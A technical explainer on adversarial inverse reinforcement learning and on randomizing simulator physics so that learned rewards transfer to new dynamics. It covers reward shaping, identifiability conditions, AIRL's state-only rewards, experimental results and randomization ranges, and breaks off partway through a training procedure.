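# Randomizing physics while learning a reward adversarially from demonstrations

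## Why can a learned reward be tied to one set of physics?

Adversarial reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, from recordings of an expert doing a task. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner trains on the discriminator's output as its reward. The methods suit tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score, such as a robot's gait or considerate driving. Much of the research uses physics simulators, where settings such as floor friction and motor strength rarely match the machine on which the result has to work. A reward that explained the expert perfectly in the simulator can then score the wrong behaviour highest under the machine's physics. One proposed remedy is to vary the physics during reward learning, and the case for it starts with how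 physics gets into a reward.

### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a transition function $T$. The transition function is the "physics", or dynamics, and gives the probability $T(s'|s,a)$ of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. In a simulator, parameters such as mass, friction, gravity and motor strength determine it. The source dynamics are those under which the expert gave the demonstrations. The target dynamics are those in which the learned reward or policy must work. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward after $t$ steps multiplied by $\gamma^t$, and reinforcement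 learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

A policy that is optimal in this plain sense typically takes a single action in each state, and so reveals very little about the reward behind it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point to the extreme case: a constant reward makes every action optimal and therefore fits any behaviour whatever. Theorists usually get round this by assuming an expert who maximizes return plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the action choices, entropy being a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads. The optimal policy is then unique and gives every action some probability:

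$$\pi^*(a|s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in $s$. How often the expert takes the second-best action now indicates how much worse that action is. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the formula reduces to the optimal policy. The formula is an assumption about experts, chosen because it makes the mathematics well behaved, and a human with a joystick may not satisfy it.

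Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations. A learner doesn't need the reward to imitate an expert, since it can copy the expert's actions directly, but the reward is useful when circumstances change. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) describe a cloned policy as tied to its training dynamics, while a reward can in principle carry over to unseen ones. The same issue arose earlier in economics. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of econometric models, which held that people's decision rules change when the policy regime changes, so a forecaster who knows only the old rules cannot predict behaviour under a new regime.

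### The adversarial loop

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, set the pattern that later methods follow:

1. Collect trajectories from the expert, and start with an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator.
2. Run the current policy in the simulator and record what it does.
3. Train the discriminator $D$ by logistic regression, so that its output is high on expert data and low on the learner's data.
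4. Convert the output into a reward, for instance $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is large where the learner's behaviour passes for the expert's.
5. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and go back to step 2.

The loop converges when the discriminator can no longer separate the two kinds of data, and at that point it outputs one half everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unfit to serve as a reward afterwards, since it no longer distinguishes anything. They give the discriminator a fixed form instead:

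$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a|s)}$$

The learner's own action probability enters the formula, so the network has to fit only $f$, and $f$ still holds information when $D$ is one half. At that point $f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a|s)$, the logarithm of the expert's action probability. (Their full method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, goes on to split $f$ into a reward term and a shaping term.)

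### Potential shaping

Even an unlimited supply of demonstrations leaves the reward partly open. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the freedom that matters most here. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and form

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this as raising the reward now and lowering it in the next period. Along a run the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the potential of the first state and the discounted potential of the last state. The first state does not depend on what the agent does, so its potential cannot change the ranking of policies,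 but the last state's potential can.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this leftover potential can make a worse final state look better. In its example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000. For any discount factor above 10/99, the shaped reward ranks the second state first. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any transformation other than potential-based shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number may change the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the MDP.

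For the entropy-regularized expert, Cao and colleagues measured the freedom exactly. Fix the observed policy, choose any value function $v$ at all, and there is exactly one reward that produces both:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

A simple count gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one per state. Robots have continuous states, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, where the reward is also undetermined wherever the expert has probability zero of going. Villin and colleagues show that changing the reward along the shaping directions leaves the expert's policy unchanged, so no number of trajectories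 from the same physics can determine the reward along those directions.

### Where the transition function enters

The formula of Ng and colleagues contains the next state $s'$. Many learned rewards, including GAIL's and the $f(s,a)$ above, take only the current state and the action as inputs. A shaping term can still hide in such a reward, but the next state has to come from somewhere, and it comes from the transition function. For deterministic physics, where $T(s,a)$ is simply the state that follows,

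$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

Fu and colleagues point out that the $T$ inside the reward is the source physics, and it stays there when the agent moves to a world with different physics. The cancellation then fails, because the reward credits the agent for reaching the state $T$ predicts, while the agent reaches a different one. This can happen even if the discriminator is not given a physics model. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that the network can learn to predict the next state internally as a by-product of learning to classify.

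A world with three states is enough to show how a learned reward can be tied to one set of physics. From state A, action L leads to B and action R leads to C, and the episode ends after B or C. The true reward is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the return from A is 0 for L and 0.9 for R.

Now suppose C has a potential of 5 and every other potential is zero, including the one at the end of the episode. In state A, the shaped reward is 0 for L and $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ for R. It is 0 in B. In C, it is the true reward of 1 minus the potential of 5, or −4. Going right therefore returns $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$, exactly as before. An expert would behave the same under either reward, so recordings from this world cannot show which one the expert follows.

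Then swap the physics, so that L leads to C and R leads to B, and keep the shaped reward frozen.

| Physics | Action in A | Next state | True return | Return on the frozen shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | L | B | 0 | 0 |
| Source | R | C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Swapped | L | C | 0.9 | −3.6 |
| Swapped | R | B | 0 | 4.5 |

Reaching C, the only state worth anything, now gives a return of −3.6, while reaching B gives 4.5. The learned reward gives 4.5 for the action R, because R led to C in the source world, and −4 in state C. Once the physics changes so that R no longer leads to C, an agent can collect the 4.5 without receiving the −4.

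The potential of 5 was an arbitrary choice, but unrestricted adversarial training also converges to a shaped reward that transfers badly to changed physics. With $\lambda = 1$, $f$ converges to $\log \pi_E(a|s)$, which equals the advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. This is the true reward shaped with the expert's own value function as the potential. In the three-state world, with a single action available in B and in C, the expert goes right about 71% of the time, so $f$ is −0.34 for R, −1.24 for L, and 0 in B and C. An entropy-regularized agent that trains on this $f$ after the swap will again go right 71% of the time, which now leads to the worthless state.

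The formula of Cao and colleagues shows that this is general. Setting $v$ to zero removes the term with the transition function and leaves $\lambda \log \pi$, which is a cloned policy written as a reward, and its optimal policy is the source policy under any physics. Fu and colleagues report several experiments in which the unrestricted reward encouraged copying the expert and failed to produce sensible behaviour once the environment changed.

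If the reward also takes the next state as an input, the shaping term can use the state that actually follows. This solves the problem for shaping alone, and Ng and colleagues' theorem then covers every MDP. In the swapped world, L would earn 4.5 on arriving in C and then lose 3.6, which gives 0.9 again. But the reward can now also depend on transitions that never occur in training. Under the source physics L never leads from A to C, so a reward of −100 for that transition changes nothing in the demonstrations, and after the swap it keeps the agent away from C. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for any function of state and action, there is a reward that is indistinguishable from the true one under the source dynamics and whose expected value under the target dynamics equals that function at every state-action pair where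 the two dynamics differ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the theorem and concludes that training data of this kind is too ambiguous to guarantee transfer. These are worst cases, and a neural network will not usually learn the most harmful of these rewards. The reward it learns for transitions absent from training depends on the network and the training procedure, since the demonstrations don't constrain it.

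### A failed policy is not yet a failed reward

A learned policy and a learned reward can each fail in a new environment, and confusing the two failures makes results hard to interpret. Suppose training in the three-state world had recovered the true reward. A policy trained on it under the source dynamics goes right, so after the swap it ends in B and earns nothing. The reward still works, since a new policy trained on it in the swapped world goes left and earns 0.9. A policy can also keep working when its reward would not transfer. If the physics changes only mildly and R still leads to C, the old policy keeps earning 0.9 whatever reward produced it, so its success is weak evidence that the reward is good.

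A learned reward can be tested directly by freezing it, training a new policy on it in the target dynamics, and scoring that policy on the true reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) defines a reward as transferring to a set of transition functions, within a margin ε, if the policy optimal for that reward under each transition function scores within ε of the best achievable true score. Measured in plain returns, the policy trained on the example's frozen shaped reward falls short by 0.9, the entire gain available.

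In Fu and colleagues' experiments, both a policy and a reward failed when the environment changed. They trained a four-legged simulated "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The GAIL policy, near-optimal on the intact body, scored −58.8 on the damaged one and did not move forward. A new policy trained on the damaged body with the true reward scored 315.5, so the task was still feasible and the old policy was the problem. In a second test, they moved the wall of a small maze between training and testing, then trained new policies on the learned rewards. This time the rewards that depended on state and action were at fault, because they drove the new policy towards the old route, which the wall now blocked.

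Re-optimization can also fail for a reason unrelated to physics. Luo and colleagues point out that the discriminator trains against a policy that keeps changing, and tends to forget the clumsy policies of the early rounds. A new policy starts out clumsy, so the final discriminator may score it wrongly even under the dynamics the reward was learned in. To attribute a failure to the change in physics, an experimenter should therefore also re-optimize under the original dynamics and compare the results.

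### The idea of varying the physics

Dynamics randomization means drawing the physical parameters anew from a chosen distribution, usually at the start of each episode. It could help reward learning because the harmless shaping terms differ from one transition function to the next. A term with the source physics built into it cancels out under that physics but in general leaves a residue under any other, as the 4.5 and the −4 did after the swap. If the reward has to account for the expert's behaviour across a range of masses and frictions, a term that makes sense under only one of them should stop fitting, and the learned reward should lie closer to the task itself. AIRL instead removes the action from the reward's inputs, so a shaping term cannot depend on where an action leads. Randomization would in principle let the reward still depend on actions, as it must if the expert cares about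 effort or energy. Villin and colleagues note that a robotics lab can change an object's mass or friction at little cost, whereas each demonstration takes a skilled human operator, so it is tempting to vary the physics for the learner and leave the expert's recordings as they are.

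## How far does a state-only reward solve the problem?

In the three-state world, the misleading 4.5 belonged to the action R in state A. AIRL's reward cannot assign a number to R because it depends only on the current state. The discriminator still has to account for the expert's choice of actions, so Fu and colleagues gave it a second network to represent the shaping.

### How AIRL splits the score

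AIRL keeps the discriminator formula from the adversarial loop but scores whole transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed. The score $f$ has two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $g$ is the reward term and $h$ is the shaping term, which enters $f$ as a potential would. Logistic regression trains both networks together. For transfer, the experimenter keeps $g$ and discards $h$. For plain imitation, Fu and colleagues use a version of AIRL whose $g$ also takes the action as an input, but their transfer guarantees require a state-only $g(s)$.

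The learner's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a,s') - \log \pi(a|s)$. Averaged over the learner's own actions, $-\log\pi$ is the entropy of its policy, so the learner maximizes the return on $f$ plus entropy. This is the same kind of problem that theorists assume the expert solves, with $\lambda = 1$.

Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, $f$ equals $\log \pi_E(a|s)$, the expert's advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, just as in the unrestricted version. If the physics is deterministic and the true reward is $r(s)$, then $Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma V(s')$, and so

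$$g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,V(s') - V(s)$$

One solution is plain: $g = r$ and $h = V$. To find the others, collect everything that depends on $s$ on the left:

$$g(s) - r(s) + V(s) - h(s) = \gamma\,\big(V(s') - h(s')\big)$$

The left side does not depend on $s'$, so $V - h$ must have the same value at every state that $s$ can lead to in one step. If such equalities connect all the states, $V - h$ is a single constant, say $-c$, which gives $h = V + c$ and $g = r + (1-\gamma)c$. The learned reward $g$ is then correct up to an additive constant, and $h$ contains the value function, which is the part that depended on the source physics.

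The added constant does not change the optimal policy in a task that runs forever. If the agent can end an episode early and the constant stops at the end, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode and a negative one rewards it for ending the episode early.

### What the theorems require

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics, if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. This definition allows no margin of error, unlike Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's.

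Their Theorem 5.1 guarantees that a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward depends only on the state and makes the expert's policy optimal in the source dynamics.
- The source dynamics are decomposable.

Decomposability formalizes the requirement that such equalities connect all the states. Two states are linked if some state can reach either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. Decomposability requires every state to be linked to every other. Fu and colleagues give a simple way to meet this condition, which is to use an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay put. Staying put links each state to its neighbours.

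A separate result for AIRL itself, Theorem C.1, proves the recovery of $g$ and $h$ derived above, under the added conditions that the dynamics are deterministic and $f$ has reached its optimum.

The three-state world is not decomposable. State A leads to B or C, which links those two, but nothing links them to A or to the end of the episode. AIRL would correctly find that C is worth 1 more than B, but it could add any constant to both values. For example, it could assign −5 to B and −4 to C. That reward still works after the swap, since a retrained agent still prefers C. If the physics instead changed so that R still led to C but L ended the episode at once, the true returns would be 0.9 for R and 0 for L. Under the learned reward, R would return −3.6 and L would return 0, so the agent would choose L.

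Theorem 5.1 does not list determinism as an assumption, but its proof requires it. The proof shows that a state-only reward can contain a shaping term only if the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action, and concludes that all successor states have the same potential. This follows if the physics is deterministic, but if transitions are random, only the averages have to be equal. For example, suppose a world has two states and every action leads to either one with probability one half. The world is decomposable because both states are successors of the same state, but the expert's choices have no effect, so every state-only reward fits the demonstrations.

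### The exact condition for one expert

Rolland and colleagues state a condition that handles chance correctly, and trace it to Cao and colleagues. Write $T_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Subtract the table of every other action from that of the first action, and stack the differences into one tall matrix $M$. If a state-only reward explains the expert, one expert's policy identifies it up to a constant exactly when

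$$\operatorname{rank} M = |\mathcal S| - 1$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. Each row of $M$ belongs to one state and compares where two actions lead from there. Multiplying a row by a potential gives the difference in expected next potential between the two actions. If the difference is zero in every row, that potential can hide in a state-only reward without changing the expert's behaviour. A constant potential always gives zero, because each row sums to zero. Rank $|\mathcal S| - 1$ means that only constants do.

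The agent's choice of action must affect, in at least one state, every quantity that could carry a hidden potential. The coin-flip world has rank 0, but the condition requires 1. The three-state world, counting the end of the episode as a fourth state, has rank 1, but the condition requires 3. A world whose state includes the weather also fails, because no action changes tomorrow's weather and a potential that depends on it cannot be detected. With deterministic physics, each nonzero row contains a single 1 and a single −1, marking two linked states, and the rank reaches $|\mathcal S| - 1$ exactly when the links connect all the states. The condition for deterministic physics is therefore the same as decomposability.

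Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that decomposability is too restrictive and hard to verify, and propose a different test. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's actions into one matrix $P$, and require that $P - I$ have rank $|\mathcal S| - 1$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. They show that large random matrices pass with high probability, and conclude that AIRL's framework is sound and that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it. The test is too weak to support that conclusion. The coin-flip world passes it, with rank 1 for two states, even though nothing about its reward can be recovered. Averaging over actions removes the comparison between actions, which contains the information about the reward. Their random matrices are also unlike a robot's dynamics,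 since they let every state reach almost every other in one step.

### Must a transferable reward be state-only?

In Theorem 5.2, Fu and colleagues prove the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Taken alone, this seems to rule out any transferable reward that penalizes actions. It also seems to conflict with Rolland and colleagues' proof that a reward of state and action can be identified up to a constant from experts acting under suitably different dynamics.

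The clash disappears because the theorem assumes, in Fu and colleagues' appendix, that the true reward depends only on the state. Without that assumption the theorem would be trivially false, since any true reward, including one with action costs, has the same optimal policy as itself under all dynamics.

The appendix proves the theorem with an example, a three-state loop in which an action-dependent reward sends the agent to the penalized state forever once two actions swap destinations. A short argument covers rewards of state and action in general. If the physics makes all actions in some state lead to the same place, those actions are equally good under a state-only true reward. They must then be equally good under a disentangled reward too, so that reward cannot vary with the action in that state.

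The theorem does not hold as written for rewards that also take the next state as an input. For example, the reward $r(s) + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ depends on $s'$, but by the theorem of Ng and colleagues it has the same optimal policies as $r(s)$ under any transition function. A state-only reward is therefore sufficient under the conditions above, but other kinds of reward can also transfer, and a state-only reward is the wrong kind if the expert cares about actions.

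### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues (2017, published at a conference in 2018) began by testing AIRL on small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions. The agent always started in state 1, and any action taken in state 0 earned a reward of 1. They report recovering the true reward up to a constant. Theorem C.1 does not cover this result because random transition tables are usually stochastic, but with four actions per state such tables almost always satisfy the rank condition.

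The transfer tests were the maze with the moved wall and the damaged "ant". The demonstrations came from an expert trained on the true reward, which the reward learner could not access. In the maze, the wall forced the agent to pass on the left during reward learning and on the right afterwards. The scores are means over five runs. All but GAIL's come from new policies trained in the altered environment.

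| Method | Inputs to the reward | Changed maze | Altered ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's old policy, without retraining | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy on the true reward | true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

Only AIRL with a state-only reward worked in either task. In the maze it almost matched training on the true reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations, but it scored only 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour as optimal or near-optimal, which fits the maze much better than the ant.

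GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator judges whole trajectories. Its state-only version also failed, but it had trouble learning even the original task, so its scores are weak evidence about state-only rewards. Two details of AIRL's set-up may have helped. The reward term $g$ was a linear function while $h$ was a neural network, which limited how complex $g$ could be. The experimenters also kept the learner's data from the previous 20 rounds as negative examples, so that the discriminator could still score clumsy policies.

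### Later tests

Two tasks with one alteration each are little evidence that AIRL's reward transfers, and AIRL did worse in much of the later work. Zhang and colleagues cite three studies from 2020 to 2022 in which it transferred poorly. They argue that the cause is off-policy algorithms, which reuse data collected by earlier versions of the policy and make reward recovery unstable. They recommend learning the reward with an on-policy algorithm and retraining in the target dynamics with an off-policy one. They report significant gains from this combination on several mazes, the disabled ant and an ant with legs of double length. Their weak rank test does not undermine this advice.

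In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) compared AIRL with their own method, TraIRL, on simulated robots with disabled legs. The two-legged "Half Cheetah" had either its rear or its front leg disabled in the source environments and both legs working in the target. The ant had a different pair of legs disabled in each environment. They trained new policies in the target on the learned rewards and scored the policies on the true reward.

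| Robot and environment | AIRL | TraIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, source with rear leg disabled | 2,574 | 4,404 | 5,052 |
| Half Cheetah, source with front leg disabled | 1,577 | 4,359 | 5,499 |
| Half Cheetah, target | 2,684 | 4,746 | 7,590 |
| Ant, first source | 1,918 | 2,714 | 3,312 |
| Ant, second source | 1,416 | 2,937 | 3,304 |
| Ant, target | 947 | 2,918 | 3,369 |

In the target environments, AIRL reached 35% of the expert's score on Half Cheetah and 28% on the ant. But it had reached only 29% to 58% in the source environments, so much of the shortfall was there before the physics changed. Gui and Doshi also partly blame poor performance in the source environments for AIRL's results in a third domain, where a robot arm learned from feeding a person and then had to scratch an itch. AIRL scored −22.4 on scratching, against −1.2 for the expert, but it had also scored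 below −13 on both feeding tasks, where the expert earned more than 11.

The comparison also favours TraIRL because TraIRL learns from two source environments, while Gui and Doshi describe AIRL as relying on one. They also used an off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm and may have run AIRL's reward learning on it, which Zhang and colleagues warn against. The results show that AIRL is fragile in practice, but they are weaker evidence against state-only rewards as such.

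The best recent result for a state-only $g$ comes from Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026). In *Does Latent Context Help?*, they learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, and at each step a ship moved to a neighbouring cell or stayed where it was. The physics is deterministic and allows staying put, so it comes close to the theorem's conditions, but nobody knows whether a captain's true reward depends only on the state.

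New agents trained on the frozen $g$ reached held-out goals in 81% of episodes, compared with 59% for an AIRL variant whose reward was an unstructured score of state and action, and 9% for random movement. A frozen GAIL discriminator reached 62%, with wide variation between runs, which is some evidence against the view that such a discriminator is useless as a reward. The results also count against Gui and Doshi's claim that AIRL's rewards cannot train new policies from scratch. However, the experiment did not test a change of physics, because the cells and the moves between them stayed the same.

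### Rewards that charge for actions

Many experts care about effort, but a state-only reward cannot represent a penalty on an action. In the three-state world, suppose R carries an energy penalty of 1.2 and C is still worth 1. In the source physics, R returns $-1.2 + 0.9 = -0.3$ and L returns 0, so an entropy-regularized expert goes left 57% of the time. With a state-only reward, AIRL can fit this behavior only by making C worth 0.33 less than B.

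After the swap, L leads to C with no penalty, for a true return of 0.9. R leads to B, which is worth nothing, and incurs a penalty of 1.2, for a true return of −1.2. An agent trained on the learned reward still prefers B, so it favours R, the worse action. The learned reward matched the expert's behaviour perfectly in the source, but it ranks B and C in the wrong order.

With two actions per state, a state-only reward can often exactly fit an expert whose true reward includes an action penalty. With more than two, the expert's action probabilities impose more equations than there are unknown state values, so usually no state-only reward fits such an expert exactly. A discriminator that can still separate expert from learner at the end of training may be a sign of this, though a badly trained learner produces the same symptom.

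### Chance

AIRL's recovery result also fails when the same action can have several outcomes. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. With $g = r$ and $h = V$, the score $f$ is 9 points higher after the good outcome than after the bad one. The discriminator then cannot settle at one half everywhere, because that requires $f = \log \pi_E(a|s)$, which is a single number for that action. Fu and colleagues describe $f$ as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The estimate is correct on average, but this does not guarantee that training recovers the true reward, even where the rank condition shows that the expert's policy contains enough information to identify it.

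*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) proposes a shaping term that accounts for transition probabilities. In experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, the method improved performance in stochastic environments and stayed competitive in deterministic ones. The method requires a learned model of the transitions, and the paper's analysis relates the loss in performance to that model's error.

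Physics simulators are mostly deterministic, so the problem is easy to overlook. It returns when friction or mass is redrawn in each episode, because the same state and action then lead to different next states, and the discriminator cannot identify the cause unless it receives the parameters.

### States that reveal the physics

The guarantee also assumes that the demonstrations constrain the reward in every state that matters later. Suppose the state includes a reading of floor friction. Demonstrations from one physics setting contain only one reading, and no state with that reading can lead to a state with another, so the states are not linked as decomposability requires. The reward for other readings then depends on how the network extrapolates. Designers can leave out the friction reading, but ordinary variables such as joint angles, speeds and contact forces also contain information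 about the physics.

Gui and Doshi make this point with the ant. Ants with different disabled legs hold their legs differently, so a reward that depends on leg positions tends to favour the source ant's posture. The torso moves much the same way whichever legs are disabled. They stress that under Theorem 5.2 state-only inputs are necessary but not sufficient for a dynamics-free reward, which is consistent with the extra conditions in Theorem 5.1.

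TraIRL is therefore designed to find the torso-like part of the state automatically. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. All the source environments share one encoder, but each has its own decoder, which pushes the compressed numbers towards what the environments have in common. The discriminator compares expert and learner on the compressed numbers only, and its output shapes a reward on the full state. For Half Cheetah, the distance between the experts' state distributions with the rear leg disabled and with no leg disabled fell from 2.83 to 1.46 after compression. Luo and colleagues' dynamics-agnostic discriminator is another attempt to keep traces of the physics away from the classifier.

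Gui and Doshi also give a theorem on when TraIRL's reward transfers, but one of its conditions is that the policy trained in the target behaves like the source experts in the compressed representation. This can't be checked before retraining in the target, so the theorem can't be used to predict failure. The compression can also discard information the task needs. On the undamaged Half Cheetah, TraIRL's reward concentrated on the torso and did not encourage coordinated leg movement, and the new policy reached only 63% of the expert's score.

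## What is randomized, and how does training change?

AIRL and TraIRL both limit what the reward can depend on. Dynamics randomization instead changes the data, so that one reward has to explain behaviour under many physics settings. The technique comes from policy training in robotics, where it helps transfer controllers from simulators to real robots. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) count it among the most widely used methods for this transfer. They use the broader term domain randomization, which also covers textures, lighting and sensor noise.

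### The distribution and the objective

Collect the physical parameters into a vector $\xi$. Each value of $\xi$ fixes a transition function $T_\xi$. The designer chooses a distribution $p(\xi)$, and the values it can produce form the randomization range. Each draw usually stays fixed for a whole episode. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, write the training objective as an average over these draws:

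$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,T_\xi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The inner expectation is the expected return under one physics setting, and the outer one averages over settings. The reward $r$ does not depend on $\xi$ because the task stays the same when the physics changes. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that, because the objective is an average, a policy can give up performance under some parameters to gain it under others. EPOpt, an earlier method they discuss, reduces this problem by optimizing only over the small share of parameters where the policy does worst.

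Two robotics projects show typical ranges. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) introduces GenMimic, a controller that makes a humanoid robot copy human movements from generated videos. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), Iannotta, Yang and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a box to a target position.

| Parameter | GenMimic humanoid | Box-pushing arm |
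|---|---|---|
| Friction | ground: 0.4 to 1.25 | box on table: 0.2 to 0.8; box against tool: 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Mass | each body part: 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal | box: 0.1 to 1 kg |
| Centre of mass | small offset at the base | up to 4 cm from the middle of the box |
| Motor strength | 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal | not varied |
| Controller gains | 0.75 to 1.25 times nominal | not varied |
| Timing | commands arrive 0 to 3 steps late | each action lasts 0.04 to 0.06 seconds |

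Both projects draw each of these values uniformly. Robots rarely face a different gravity, but simulated benchmarks often vary it. Iannotta and colleagues also tested a pendulum whose gravity, length and mass each ranged from 0.1 to 2 times the standard value.

The widest ranges often account for effects the simulator leaves out. GenMimic varies motor strength over a threefold range to cover battery level and motor wear, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries.

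Randomizing parameters over wide ranges doesn't guarantee that training covers combinations of extreme values. If three parameters vary independently and uniformly, all three fall in the top tenth of their ranges once in a thousand draws on average. Iannotta and colleagues trained on 400 sampled combinations, so at that rate, fewer than one on average would have had a heavy box with high friction on both surfaces.

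Designers usually set the ranges by judgement, but some methods adjust them. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one method that widens the ranges as the policy succeeds and another that estimates them from recorded real-world data.

### Three practices under one name

Randomizing physics can change how a policy trains on an existing reward, or how the reward itself is learned. GenMimic randomizes physics only in policy training. Its engineers wrote the reward by hand, combining terms for tracking the reference movement with penalties for things such as foot slip, and randomization does not change the reward.

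Randomizing the physics during policy training does not repair a finished reward that is wrong for some of those physics. Suppose an agent trains on the frozen shaped reward from the three-state world, half the time under the source physics and half the time under the swapped physics. Even if it observes which physics applies, it picks R in both cases, because the frozen reward gives R a higher return than the alternative under both the source physics (0.9 versus 0) and the swapped physics (4.5 versus −3.6). Its true returns are 0.9 and 0, so it averages 0.45, while the best possible average is 0.9.

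During reward learning, randomization changes the data that the discriminator compares. Write $\rho^\pi_\xi$ for the occupancy measure of the learner under setting $\xi$, meaning the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair, and $\rho^E_\xi$ for the expert's. Leaving out the entropy term, the adversarial objective becomes

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_E}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E_\xi}\big[\log D\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi_\xi}\big[\log(1-D)\big]$$

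where $p_E$ is the distribution of physics settings in the demonstrations. Ordinary adversarial imitation is the case in which $p_E$ and $p$ both put all their weight on the source dynamics.

In learner-side randomization, $p_E$ stays on the source dynamics and only $p$ covers a range of dynamics. The robotics paper *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) uses this arrangement. Its discriminator compares the robot's movement with reference motion data, while the simulator varies friction from 0.35 to 1.65 and body mass by up to a kilogram either way. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) also varies body mass, and pushes the robot at random every 15 seconds. In both papers the stated purpose is to help the policy transfer from the simulator to the real robot, so any effect on the learned reward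 is a by-product.

In two-sided randomization, $p_E$ spreads out too, so someone has to demonstrate the task under several physics settings. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test a version called DR-AIRL, which picks environments at random from a prepared set, collects expert demonstrations in each and trains the learner in the same ones. (RIME, one of their comparison methods, also uses demonstrations from several environments but learns a policy and no reward.)

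### One training iteration

With randomization, the adversarial loop runs as follows. The notes in italics mark the points where the designer has to choose.

1. Draw a batch of parameter vectors $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_k$ from $p(\xi)$. *Choose the parameters, their ranges, and whether to keep a small fixed set or draw new values each time.*
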